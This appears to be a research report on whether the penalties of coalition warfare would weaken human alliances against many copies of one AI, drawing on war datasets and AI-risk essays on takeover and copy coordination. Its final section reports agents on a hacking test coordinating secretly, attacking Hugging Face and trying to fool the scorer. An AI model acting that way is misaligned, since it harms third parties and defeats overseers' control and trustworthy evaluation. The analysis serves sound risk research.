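# Do the costs of fighting as a coalition carry over to human alliances against a unified AI?

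## Why would a penalty on wartime coalitions matter in a contest with an AI?

A coalition is two or more states or other armed groups that coordinate their fighting against a common opponent. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States formed one against Germany in the Second World War. An alliance is a formal promise of military help that states make before a war begins, and allies do not always fight as a coalition. Italy, for example, was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, but it stayed out of the war that summer and joined the other side the next year.

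Partners in a coalition pool their troops and money, but they also get in each other's way. One may hold back its divisions in the hope that another will take the heaviest losses, two generals may want command of the same offensive, and a government that has had enough of the war may make its own terms with the enemy. Each such source of loss is a friction, and together the frictions make up the coalition penalty, which is the fighting strength a coalition loses compared with a single state that has the same total resources. The definition holds resources equal because a coalition with enough of them can win often and still waste much of what it has. Win rates therefore don't measure the penalty, even though Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2022), in *A century of coalitions in battle*, found that coalitions won more often than belligerents fighting alone.

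Political scientists have studied coalitions that fought other human states and armies. This report concerns coalitions facing a unified adversary, one whose parts all pursue one goal and act on one plan. In the case that worries people who write about AI risk, the adversary is many copies of one AI system. Each copy is a running instance of the same model, with the same trained parameters (the numbers that training sets and that govern the model's behaviour). Humans facing such an opponent would presumably still have separate governments and armies. Whether that would make them lose depends first on how large a lead they start with.

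### The argument from 99 groups

An argument by Paul Christiano (2019) suggests that division need not hurt humans at all. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he imagined a world in which humans control 99% of all resources and an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people want, controls the other 1%. Suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, and each is as good at gaining influence as the AI. No group is then in a worse position than the AI, so the groups and the AI should all finish with equal shares of influence, which leaves humans as a whole with about 99%. The assumption in the title is that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win it a similar amount of influence. Christiano asked for this influence to be "flexible", so that people can decide later how to use it.

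The 99 groups come from a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, every player picks an action and receives a share of a fixed prize, where no share is negative and the shares add up to one. The split may also depend on some unknown fact. The game is symmetric if swapping players, together with their actions, swaps their shares in the same way. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact is, if it knows how its opponents choose their actions.

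In the proof, the large coalition forms k − 1 teams, each the size of the rival, and each team independently chooses its actions in the same way as the rival. By symmetry, every team has the same expected share as the rival. These k equal shares cannot add up to more than one, so the rival's expected share is at most 1/k. When k is 100, the coalition's expected share is 99%.

As Taylor pointed out, the teams never have to agree with each other on anything, and the members of a team need to coordinate only as well as the rival's members do. This is a strength of the argument, but it is also why division brings no disadvantage in it. The symmetry condition treats any two sets of players of equal size as interchangeable, so it assumes that a human team the size of the AI plans and acts as well as the AI. The condition fails if a team needs a week to settle what the AI settles in a second, or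 if its members quietly want different things. The fixed prize removes another disadvantage of division. Because the shares always add up to one, the 99 teams can compete with each other as hard as they compete with the AI, and humans as a whole lose nothing by it. In a war, they would be destroying part of what they were fighting over.

Taylor also noted that good ways of gaining resources depend on an agent's position, and that it is not obvious how to adapt another agent's strategy to work from a different position.

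With a smaller majority, the guarantee weakens even without friction. Suppose humans have 60% of the players and the AI has 40%. The humans can form only one team as large as the AI, with a third of them left over, so the theorem guarantees them only half of the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games half is all they can get. In one such game, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays one unit, and those who chose the other colour split the total equally. Two players who work together and always pick different colours will beat the other three. The three do best by splitting two and one, but they still pay two units and get back only 1.5. If everyone started with one unit, the three end up with 2.5 of the five units, which is half.

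Christiano considered his assumption a good enough approximation to reason with, and he listed eleven ways in which it could fail. The ninth is that AIs may have values that are easy to state formally, strike explicit compromises and form a very efficient coalition, while humans cannot form 99 others to compete with it. He did not expect this to be a big problem, because people who want flexible influence can divide their gains equitably, hold votes, rely on trusted parties or run lotteries that concentrate resources in fewer hands. He added that many of these devices work much better among people with similar preferences or a reasonable level of trust, conditions that are hard for rival governments to meet.

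He also remarked that a large human majority can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying its strategy. This is probably the more realistic picture of a conflict, and the coalition penalty matters in it because ninety-nine groups can each copy a strategy on their own but will usually have to act together to stop an opponent. According to a summary in the comments under Christiano's post, humans who hold 99% of resources will likely keep them if they have solved the alignment problem and are not fighting among themselves.

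### When a penalty decides the outcome

A human coalition could be less efficient than an AI and still lead if it had enough extra resources. Let a side's effective strength be its resources times its efficiency, and set the AI's efficiency at 1. If humans have resources H, the AI has resources A and the coalition's efficiency is e, then humans lead as long as e × H is larger than A. The break-even efficiency is A divided by H.

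| Human resources | AI resources | Break-even efficiency | Human strength at efficiency 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.01 | 59.4 against 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.11 | 54 against 10 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.33 | 45 against 25 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 36 against 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 30 against 50 |

In Christiano's example of 99 to 1, humans can lose almost all of their efficiency and still lead, so the coalition penalty hardly affects who is ahead. At 60 to 40, an efficiency of 0.6 turns a comfortable lead into a narrow deficit. Several small frictions can erase the lead without any single dramatic failure. Four independent frictions that each reduce the coalition's strength by a tenth leave it with 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, just under the break-even point of about 0.67.

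The size of the lead also matters if influence is proportional to strength. For example, Christiano wrote in his eleventh failure that if the AI devotes all its resources to influencing the future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, it would not be surprising for the AI to end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. (The exact figure under the proportional rule is about 9%.) Humans would remain far ahead, but would have lost about eight percentage points of influence.

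*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) presents a more detailed model, in which a coalition's power depends on its members' raw capabilities and on how much effort each exerts. Members can free-ride, contributing less because they will share the benefits of victory anyway, and they can compete with each other, so the coalition's power is not simply the sum of its members' capabilities. Using data on international disputes, the study estimates what determines each country's "force multiplier" and finds that demographic and economic characteristics matter more than regime type. The single number e in the table therefore combines at least two things, how hard the partners try and how well they fight at a given level of effort, and a threat could change one without changing the other.

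The linear rule also simplifies in other ways. It treats efficiency as constant, though a coalition of forty governments may well waste a larger share of its strength than a coalition of three. It assumes that soldiers, factories and computer chips can be added into one total, but there is no agreed method for doing this. It also doesn't specify how much a lead in strength improves the chance of winning. Economists and political scientists model this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its probability of winning. In the simplest version, a side's probability is its share of the combined strength, so 36 against 40 gives humans a 47% chance. If the formula squares each side's strength first, which suits contests where a small advantage matters a lot, the chance falls to 45%.

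The table's larger omission is time, because its shares are fixed. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned blog post, treats the danger from AI as a path along which humanity starts with all the power and ends with roughly none. Suppose the AI's resources double every year while the humans' stay constant. Starting from 1 against 99, the AI catches up in a little over six and a half years. With human efficiency at 0.6, it catches up about nine months sooner, and that difference is the same whatever the starting shares. Against an opponent that grows this fast, the penalty mainly shortens the time in which a coalition can still act from strength, and a 99 to 1 advantage is less safe than it looks in the table's first row.

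### What a measurement from past wars can tell

The natural source for a value of e is the record of past wars, but a relation measured in those wars carries over to a contest with a unified AI only if the conditions that produced it are also present there. Suppose the records showed that partners tend to leave a coalition when the war goes badly for them. Part of the reason would be that the enemy offered terms and could be expected to keep them. Against an AI that offers no terms, or that nobody believes, a losing partner may gain nothing by leaving, and the old rate of exit would be a poor guide to the new one. An AI that made better offers than any past enemy could push the rate up. Applying a past rate therefore requires knowing what produced it, and this has to be worked out separately for each friction because they have different causes.

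Even if the coalition penalty carried over perfectly to a contest with an AI, it would miss part of the difference between a coalition and a unified adversary. The penalty is measured against single states, which are not fully unified either. A state's army and navy compete for money, its officers pass flattering reports up the chain, and its ministries have aims of their own. Because these problems are already present in the single states used for comparison, the measured penalty does not include them. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that companies tend to stop growing at a certain size for a related reason, which is that coordination costs among people rise faster than the number of people involved. If all the workers were AGIs (artificial general intelligences, able to do the full range of human work) that served the chief executive's intentions, the essay argues,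 the company would avoid almost all the internal costs that come from differences in values, such as monitoring staff or guarding against employees who serve themselves.

Humans facing a unified AI would therefore lose efficiency twice, once for being a coalition instead of a single state and once for being made up of states instead of copies. Suppose a coalition is 0.8 times as efficient as a single state, and a single state is 0.8 times as efficient as the AI. If humans had 60 units of strength before these losses and the AI had 40, either loss alone would leave humans ahead, 48 to 40. Both together would reduce their efficiency to 0.64 and put them behind, 38.4 to 40. Both values of 0.8 are invented. War records can help estimate the first, but nobody has measured the second, since no state has fought such an opponent. The essay on AGI companies offers reasoning but no data, and its claim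 covers only the losses caused by differences in values.

The second factor also depends on whether the humans have AI systems that reliably serve them. If they do, their organisations can make some of the same savings as the AI's. The same essay predicts that some countries will put all their productive resources under one AGI for this reason. Christiano's argument also relies on the possibility of such systems, and he named the failure to build aligned AI as the most important way his assumption could break down.

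### Two claims about how this contest would differ

People who expect a contest with an AI to be unlike past wars usually rely on one of two opposing claims. The first is that copies share goals and communicate without loss, which would make the AI more efficient than any state. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a Google in which copies of an AI version of the chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers, and every employee works only for the firm's bottom line. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* adds that one AI could give another a skill by copying parameters, without language or contracts. A reader of that post wondered whether this would still hold if models keep learning after deployment. Copies might also want the same thing but fail to keep each other informed, or exchange everything they know but disagree about what to do with it.

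The second claim is that the human partners would stop haggling because each would have a survival stake, meaning that defeat could bring its destruction or a permanent loss of control. Ronald Reagan gave the classic version in December 1985, when he recalled telling the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev how much easier their talks would be if another species threatened the Earth from space: "We'd forget all the little local differences that we have between our countries" (Reagan Foundation, 1985). *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies a recent version to the stage before any fighting. It argues that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and other powers believed their own survival depended on nobody building a superintelligence, they could bring a reluctant state into line. Both versions assume that leaders already see the threat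 as aimed at all of them. A government that expected the AI to spare it, or to destroy its rivals first, would face a different calculation.

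## Do coalitions fight worse than single states?

In most of the lists political scientists have compiled of who fought whom, with what forces and with what result, coalitions do at least as well as states that fought alone. But these results combine the losses from friction between partners with the advantages that partners bring, so the losses are hard to isolate. Measuring them directly would require pairs of wars that differed only in whether a given set of resources belonged to one state or to several, and no such pairs exist.

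### The record of 492 battles

Rosella Cappella Zielinski and Ryan Grauer built the Belligerents in Battle dataset, which covers 492 major battles in 62 interstate wars between 1900 and 2003. Of the 984 sides in these battles, 228 were battlefield coalitions, meaning that forces from at least two political communities fought together in the same area of operations. *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer 2022) reports that these coalitions won almost 54% of their battles, while forces without partners won 45%. The coalitions also suffered fewer casualties.

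A battlefield coalition is narrower than a wartime coalition. Soviet troops fought no significant battle beside British or American troops in the Second World War, so the dataset treats the Soviet Union and the Western Allies as fighting separately. A comparison of battles therefore leaves out friction between these partners, such as their long quarrel over when to open a second front in France.

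Much of the coalitions' advantage comes from the United States, according to the notes to a longer article on the same dataset. When battles involving American forces are excluded, coalitions win less often than solo forces, though the gap is too small to distinguish from chance, and the difference in casualties is no longer significant. Coalitions with American forces had 3.2 members on average, against 2.3 for the others, and fielded 58.3% of the troops in their battles, against 50.5%. They therefore outnumbered their enemies by about 7 to 5, while the other coalitions fought at roughly even strength.

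About a third of the 228 coalitions included American forces, so excluding them leaves roughly 150. A win rate from 150 battles has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points, and the real margin is wider because battles in the same war have a lot in common. A moderate coalition penalty could easily go undetected.

The record divides similarly by whether a coalition had a pre-war defence treaty. Coalitions without one won 46.9% of their battles, against 45.3% for solo forces, again no real difference. These coalitions fought on home ground more often (55.9% of the time, against 40.9%), which should help through shorter supply lines and knowledge of the terrain. Their similar win rate is only weak evidence that a coalition penalty cancelled out the home advantage, because the side fighting at home is often the one that a stronger state has chosen to attack.

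The gap is wider between experienced coalitions and new ones. Coalitions in which at least two members had recently fought a major battle together won nearly 60% of the time. The others won only 40%, which is worse than the record of forces fighting alone. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer attribute this largely to disputes over who commands, which new partners have to settle while under attack. Some of the gap probably comes from how experience was measured. Partners also counted as experienced once they had fought together often enough in the current war, and a coalition destroyed in its first battle had no chance to qualify that way. Experience made no difference to coalitions that included American forces or to those made up only of democracies.

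Experience fighting together did not keep losses low either. In the two world wars, 85% of coalitions had members who had fought together before, compared with about 70% in other wars. Yet the world war coalitions lost 27% of their troops on average, while the others lost 17.6%. How fierce the war was evidently mattered more than how well the partners knew each other.

In *Better Together Or Alone?*, a set of slides on 130 battles of the two world wars, Cappella Zielinski, Grauer and Poast reported that democracies won 65% of the time alone and 64% in coalition. Non-democracies won 30% alone and 50% in coalition, but the 50% is based on only 18 cases, and the margin of error for the difference just about includes zero. They argued that democracies fight well enough alone to have little to gain from partners.

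The same slides contain weak evidence that larger coalitions fight worse. Coalitions of two had an average loss-exchange ratio (enemy losses for each loss of their own) of 2.62, while coalitions of three or more averaged 1.99, about a quarter lower. The slides give no margin of error, and the larger coalitions may simply have fought harder battles.

### Whole wars since 1816

An army can win most of its battles and still lose the war, so war outcomes need to be studied separately. Daniel Morey's *Military coalitions and the outcome of interstate wars* (2016) found that, between 1816 and 2007, coalitions were more likely to win than states fighting outside a coalition. Morey judged that fighting with partners had drawbacks, but that the benefits were larger. The result held when he controlled for selection (the possibility that coalitions enter easier wars) and endogeneity (the possibility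 that states form coalitions because they expect to win).

Similarly, Graham, Gartzke and Fariss found in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* that states with more partners were more likely to win wars and militarised disputes between 1816 and 2000. They argued that this explains why democracies tend to win their wars, because democracies fight in larger coalitions and coalition size accounts for most of their advantage.

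The evidence is firmer for disputes in general than for wars. *Regime Type, Coalition Size, and Victory*, the appendix to that article by Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, reports that the effect of coalition size in wars is significant only at the loose 10% level when size is measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives a second partner more weight than a 20th. The effect is strong in a sample of more than 4,000 observations that includes disputes short of war. It is also significant in wars alone under a different statistical model, which estimates partnership and victory jointly.

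In a conference paper, *Successful Military Coalitions*, Morey (2018) went on to ask which coalitions win. He ranked them by how much control over their armies the members gave up. Under independent commands, the partners agree on a plan and each carries out its own part. Under a joint command, a committee of commanders is in charge. Under a unified command, one commander gives operational orders to all the partners' forces.

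Morey treated each side in each war as one case, which gave him 188 cases. This avoids a problem with studies that count each state separately, which record three coalition victories when three partners win one war together and so give large coalitions the most weight. He also split the world wars by theatre, since Germany and Japan, for example, did not coordinate their fighting.

| Command structure | Coalitions in Morey's list | Predicted chance of victory | p-value against no coalition |
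|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 0.21 | – |
| Independent commands | 3 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Joint command | 10 | 0.49 | 0.052 |
| Unified command | 17 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, only coalitions with unified commands do clearly better than sides without a coalition, though those with joint commands fall just short. None of the differences between command types meets that cut-off. The p-value is about 0.31 between independent and joint commands, about 0.45 between joint and unified, and about 0.09 between independent and unified.

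The list includes only three coalitions with independent commands: the Balkan states that defeated the Ottoman Empire in 1912–13 and the Arab states that fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. The 0.33 is largely an interpolation, because Morey's main model assumes that each step toward unified command multiplies the odds by the same amount. When he dropped that assumption, the estimates for independent and joint commands fell and became less certain, while unified commands kept a clear advantage.

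The 0.21 describes a hypothetical side with the model's other variables held at fixed values, and lone states as a group did much better. Without controls, the model implies a chance of about 42% for sides outside a coalition and about 71% for coalitions with a unified command.

Morey noted that no coalition in his data lost to another coalition with a weaker command structure, although he based this on only two wars. The war of 1866 is nearly an exception. Morey coded Austria and its German allies as having a unified command, and they lost to Prussia and Italy. He did not count Prussia and Italy as a coalition because he found no joint plan between them.

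### The cost of one more state

Morey's model also comes closest in this literature to measuring a coalition penalty. Besides the command structure, it includes the number of states on each side, the number of democracies, which side started the war, and the ratio of the two sides' capabilities. Because the capability ratio is held fixed, the coefficient on the number of states roughly estimates how a side's chances change when the same resources are divided among more governments.

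In Morey's logistic regression, the coefficient of −0.463 means that each additional state multiplies the odds of victory (the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning) by e^−0.463, or about 0.63. A side's chance of victory would fall from 50% to 39% with one added state and to 28% with two. The standard error is 0.209, so the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 0.42 to 0.95, a reduction in the odds of between 58% and 5% per added state.

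Graham and his colleagues found that more partners help, but they held different things fixed than Morey did. They controlled for the capabilities of the state and its opponent, but not for those of its partners in the models that count partners. Their estimate for each additional partner therefore includes the effect of its army and factories. Morey's coefficient describes a partner who adds nothing to the coalition's total capabilities. The two results seem to conflict, but both can be true if the capabilities partners bring usually outweigh the disadvantages of adding them.

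In Morey's model, each democracy on a side multiplies that side's odds by about 2.2, so adding a democratic partner improves them on balance, by a factor of about 1.4. Each step toward a stronger command structure multiplies the odds by almost 2. If the added partners are not democracies, the coefficients together imply the following odds for a coalition, relative to a single state with the same measured resources.

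| Command structure | 2 states | 3 states | 4 states | 5 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commands | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Joint command | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Unified command | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

A coalition with independent commands is worse off than a single state once it has three members. With a joint command the break-even point is about four members, and with a unified command it is between five and six. This pattern is plausible, but the estimate for two states under a unified command is much less so. It would mean that splitting a country's resources between two governments and putting a single general in charge multiplies its odds of victory by nearly five. More likely, states that trust each other enough to put their armies under one commander have other advantages that the model does not measure.

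A contest success function can convert the factor of 0.63 into lost strength. If a side's odds of winning equal its strength divided by the enemy's, each additional state wastes 37% of the side's strength. If the formula squares both strengths first, the loss is 21%. These losses are large, but there is good reason to distrust them, because resources have little estimated effect in the model. The coefficient on the capability ratio is 0.069 and isn't statistically significant at the usual level. If we take it at face value, a side would need to raise its capability ratio from 1 to 1 to almost 8 to 1 to make up for one additional state.

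The trouble is partly how researchers measure resources. The standard score, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Morey added up the scores of all the states on a side. As he acknowledged, this assumes that partners combine their forces perfectly and send everything they have. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* argues that free-riding breaks this assumption. Distance does too, even for a state that fights alone. Some of the −0.463 therefore reflects soldiers who were counted but never sent. That part might be much smaller against a nearby or global enemy.

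Coalition members are also hard to count. Morey's count for the United Nations coalition in Korea rises to 14 states after China's intervention. Graham and colleagues list 22 for the same war, including Luxembourg, which counts as much as Britain. If each additional state multiplies the odds of victory by 0.63, the eight-state difference between the two counts would cut those odds to about a fortieth.

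In some models in the same appendix, Graham and his colleagues replaced the number of partners with the partners' combined capability score, which gives another possible measure of how well partners pool their strength. If pooling were perfect, a unit of capability should help a state equally whether the state or a partner holds it. In the wars-only sample, partners' capability appears to help much less, with a coefficient of 1.18 compared with 5.23 for the state's own. The estimate for partners has a standard error of 1.07, however, so they could be useless or worth more than half as much as the state's own forces. In the larger sample of disputes, the partners' coefficient is the higher of the two, at 2.38 compared with 1.86. Perhaps partners impress an opponent in a crisis more than they help in a war, but these estimates are too noisy to establish that.

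### Who chooses to fight beside whom

States don't join coalitions at random, which can raise or lower coalitions' win rates. A government that expects one side to win has a reason to join it and share the spoils. Turkey, for example, declared war on Germany in February 1945, when the outcome was no longer in doubt. Governments also band together when an enemy is too strong for any of them alone, and these coalitions start from a worse position than the average lone state. A dataset that mixes the two kinds can show a small advantage for coalitions even if partnership makes states fight much worse, or a small disadvantage even if partnership does no harm.

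A state that faces a large, united coalition may give in before any fighting starts, so the crisis never enters a list of wars. The coalitions that do fight will tend to be those whose enemies thought they could win, perhaps because they saw that the partners disagreed. War data therefore make coalitions look weaker than they generally are. Including disputes short of war, as Graham and his colleagues did, reduces this problem but adds many confrontations in which nobody fought.

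The choice of a command structure raises the same difficulty. Morey coded almost every coalition at the highest level of integration it reached. The Western Allies in the First World War count as a unified command, although they fought without one from August 1914 until the German offensive of spring 1918. They won a few months later, as large American reinforcements were arriving. A unified command helps a coalition survive, but surviving a long war also makes a coalition more likely to be coded as unified, because one that collapses in its first year has no chance to unify its command.

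Statistical controls can remove some of these effects, and Morey attempted this in a 2016 study. But controls work only as well as the researcher's model of why states join, and there are few wars to fit such a model to. The table of command structures is based on thirty coalitions, and the estimates could change substantially if two or three of the wars had ended differently.

Win rates also don't measure what was spent or lost in winning. Weitsman's *With a Little Help from Our Friends?*, written during the American war in Iraq, argued that coalitions can raise the cost of a war and lower the chance of winning it. It gives three examples. In March 2003, Australian pilots called off 40 bombing missions because their own rules of engagement did not allow the attacks. The same month, two American aircraft fired on a British patrol near Basra while the British tried to reach them on a radio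 frequency the pilots were not using. The Czech contingent cost the United States about $43,478 per soldier in the 2005 fiscal year.

These cases show that the frictions exist, but they can't show that America would have done better alone. Partners had fewer than 7,000 troops in Iraq at the time, compared with 146,000 Americans, which was too few to win the war or do much to lose it on the battlefield. Weitsman's argument was mainly about morale and public support, which she thought suffered each time a partner left. Alex Weisiger has studied such exits statistically. Weitsman also described a financial benefit of fighting as a coalition. In the 1991 Gulf War, other countries contributed about $54 billion towards an estimated American cost of $61 billion.

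Her essay points to another reason why a list of members is a poor measure of military strength. The American government recruited and paid many partners to make the invasion of Iraq look legitimate, including Moldova, which sent 12 soldiers. We can learn something about diplomacy from a study that counts such partners, but very little about whether armies fight well together.

### Divisions inside a single army

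The single states in these comparisons differ greatly in how united they are. Jason Lyall's book *Divided Armies* (2020) examines 250 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 and measures what he calls military inequality. His score weights each ethnic group's share of an army by how the state treated that group before the war. The weight is 0 if the group's members were full citizens, 0.5 if the state discriminated against them, and 1 if the state had used violence against them as a group. An army with 40% of its soldiers from a group facing discrimination, and the rest full citizens, would score 0.2.

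Armies with higher scores tended to lose more soldiers for each enemy they killed, and more of their men deserted or defected. Their commanders were also more likely to place units behind the front to shoot soldiers who ran. Like a coalition with reluctant members, such an army uses part of its strength to keep its own people in the fight.

Cappella Zielinski and Grauer's battle data counted colonial troops under imperial command as part of the empire's own forces, so a British army with Indian divisions could be recorded as a belligerent fighting alone. Coalitions without American forces did about as well as solo forces, perhaps partly because some of the solo forces were also divided. Two democracies that treat their soldiers as equal citizens could plausibly field a more united force than one empire.

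Lyall's results also suggest that division inside states makes armies fight worse, by an amount that varies a good deal from army to army. The coalition penalty leaves out this loss. The results don't provide a figure for an army without any division, since even soldiers with equal rights can be afraid, misinformed or loyal to different generals.

### What a human coalition could borrow from these numbers

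None of these studies gives a value for the efficiency e that decides whether a human coalition with more resources than an AI is also stronger. Morey's factor of 0.63 per state comes closest, but it gives implausible results for large coalitions. For forty governments, it would multiply the odds by 0.63 thirty-nine times, reducing them to about one seventy-millionth. The battlefield coalitions in Cappella Zielinski and Grauer's data had two or three members on average, and nobody knows how size affects performance in coalitions far larger than that.

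The coalitions' better win rate does not carry over to a human alliance against an AI either. Much of it seems to come from extra resources, as the American coalitions' advantage in numbers suggests. When Britain joined France in 1914, it added its army to France's. But an estimate that gives humans 60% of the world's resources and the AI 40% already counts every possible human partner. A government that joins the coalition lets it use part of that 60% that would otherwise sit idle, without raising the total.

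Data on past coalitions probably overstate how well humans would fight together against an AI, because the members had usually picked each other, or at least agreed to fight together, and states that distrusted each other too much could stay out. A coalition against an AI that threatened everyone would have less choice about its members. It might need China, Russia and the United States at once, as well as private companies that own computing power. These datasets contain no comparable coalition, although those that formed in desperation against a stronger state are a better guide than those that formed to divide up a weak one. The troop counts in Belligerents in Battle also cover only land forces, so they offer little evidence about a conflict fought mainly over data centres and networks.

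Some differences between coalitions seem more likely than any average to carry over to a contest with an AI, because it is easy to imagine the same causes at work there. Partners who had not recently fought together won 40% of their battles, and the great powers would start in that group. The United States and China, for example, last fought on the same side in 1945. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer recommend planning for established procedures to break down. They consider joint exercises useful but no replacement for combat experience, which a coalition can gain only if it survives its first battles.

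## Would copies of one AI share the same goals?

A human coalition would face a weaker opponent if the AI's copies also held back effort, competed with each other or made separate deals. People who expect copies to do none of this usually reason that all instances of a model share one set of goals. A goal here means an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about, whether or not the system feels anything about it.

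### The argument from copying

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, describes several ways companies lose when their people want different things. They have to monitor staff, they miss profitable trades when one side knows more than the other and might be lying, they spend money proving their honesty, and they get stuck in arrangements that nobody would keep if everyone could change at once. Copies of an AGI could avoid these losses without an explicit utility function (a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is). It would be enough for them all to try to do what the same person wanted. Considering only output, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the entire economy.

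Dai had already argued, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that even AIs with different goals could merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions. If one AI maximises U and another maximises V, they could build a successor that maximises wU + (1 − w)V, where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that they settle by bargaining. After the merger, no separate parties would remain to cheat each other. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. But he thought an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not.

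Merging is more speculative than copying. Today's language models have no explicit utility functions to add together, and each party would have to check that the other had described its goals truthfully. AIs could perhaps negotiate a compromise and build a successor to carry it out. But governments negotiate compromises too, and the hard part is usually trusting each other to keep them.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a Google run by copies of an AI chief executive. A central AI would keep sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they had learned, which would help keep the copies alike by giving them less time to drift apart. Patel gave this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and conflict could still arise in two ways. The copies running the firm would know far more than its shareholders, who would find it harder to tell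 whether the firm was serving them. Patel also considered giving more capital and computing power to departments that performed well, which would give copies that cared about their own department something to compete for.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was less confident that many copies would act as one. In *AGIs as collectives*, he described groups of individually intelligent AIs that may start out identical and cooperate because it suits each of them. He thought such a group would probably pursue goals less consistently than a single AI of equal intelligence, since its members might work toward different ends. Competition between them could also make the group more dangerous, much as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. Retraining the group might not be easy, because a member that starts to learn a new skill can disrupt the others and then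 learn from the resulting drop in reward to stop trying.

### Two copies that each want "my task to succeed"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that copies have the same parameters, that they have the same goals, and that their goals concern the same object.

| What the copies have in common | Example | Do their aims conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | One copy works for a company and another for its competitor | Yes, wherever the employers' interests do |
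| Parameters and the wording of a goal | Each copy wants "my task to succeed" | Yes, if the tasks compete for anything |
| Parameters and the object of a goal | Each copy wants as many of the tasks as possible to succeed | No |

Two copies of an AI can have the same goal, stored in identical parameters, and still want different things. King Francis I of France is supposed to have said that he and the emperor Charles V agreed perfectly, because they both wanted Milan. Two copies that each want "my task to succeed" agree in the same way, since "my" refers to a different task for each copy.

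Suppose copies A and B share ten hours of computing time. Each hour raises A's chance of success by eight percentage points but B's by only four, because B's task is harder. If each cares only about its own task, their interests conflict over every hour, as two strangers' would. If they settle on an even split, A has a 40% chance and B a 20% chance, for a total of 0.6 expected successes. If both instead want as many total successes as possible, they will agree to give A all ten hours. That yields 0.8 expected successes, so the even split falls a quarter short of what they could have achieved.

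Copies with separate aims can still cooperate. One discovery might help both A and B with their tasks, although each would rather the other took the risks of finding it. Copies may be able to avoid this free-riding in a way that strangers can't. If A knows that B is running the same model on the same information, A can reason that B will make the same choice, so if one shirks, both will. This reasoning doesn't require a shared goal, but it gets weaker when their situations differ, for example when A has an hour left to work and B has a week.

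Copies with goals of this kind could combine against humans, as states with rival ambitions have combined against a common enemy. They would then be a coalition too, and would have frictions of their own.

### How identical copies could come to want different things

The most obvious reason copies of one AI might have different goals is that they receive different instructions. A language model today gets most of its specific aims from the text it receives at the start of a job, and two copies can receive opposite orders. Dai's argument avoids this problem by assuming that all the copies serve one person. Copies that each served a different client could work against each other despite having the same training.

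Copies can also diverge because they have different memories. A copy that has seen others break a rule without punishment may conclude that the rule doesn't matter, while one that hasn't seen this keeps following it. Chance adds to these differences, because language models usually generate text partly at random, and a small difference early in a long task can lead to a large one later.

Later training changes the parameters themselves. A commenter on Ngo's essay ranked AIs from most to least alike: those identical down to the last bit, those with the same network but no shared memories, and those whose networks were further trained from a common starting network. Specialists trained this way would no longer strictly be copies, though people might still call them that.

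A good reply is that a goal about the state of the world would not diverge as copies received different instructions or formed different memories. Suppose training has left a model with the goal that the world should contain as many solar panels as possible. A copy in Oslo and a copy in Seoul may have different orders and memories, but both have that goal. Their experiences can change their beliefs about how to get more panels, and they would follow or work around their orders in pursuing it.

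This reply assumes that the goal is exact, that it is stored in the parameters rather than the instructions, and that later training does not change it. A vaguer goal, such as a good future, would leave room for copies with different experiences to fill in the details differently. Nobody knows whether training will produce goals about the world. It could produce an AI whose goal is a high score on its current task, and copies of that AI would be in the position of A and B.

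### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, an accident at OpenAI brought many copies with separate tasks into contact. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own over many steps. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

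OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string from a target program by using one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to do this way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

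About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Each agent had been told to complete its own task, but they had good reasons to work together. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read through their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in a forbidden way. A general method of fooling the scorer would help them all, and a pass for one agent took nothing away from the others.

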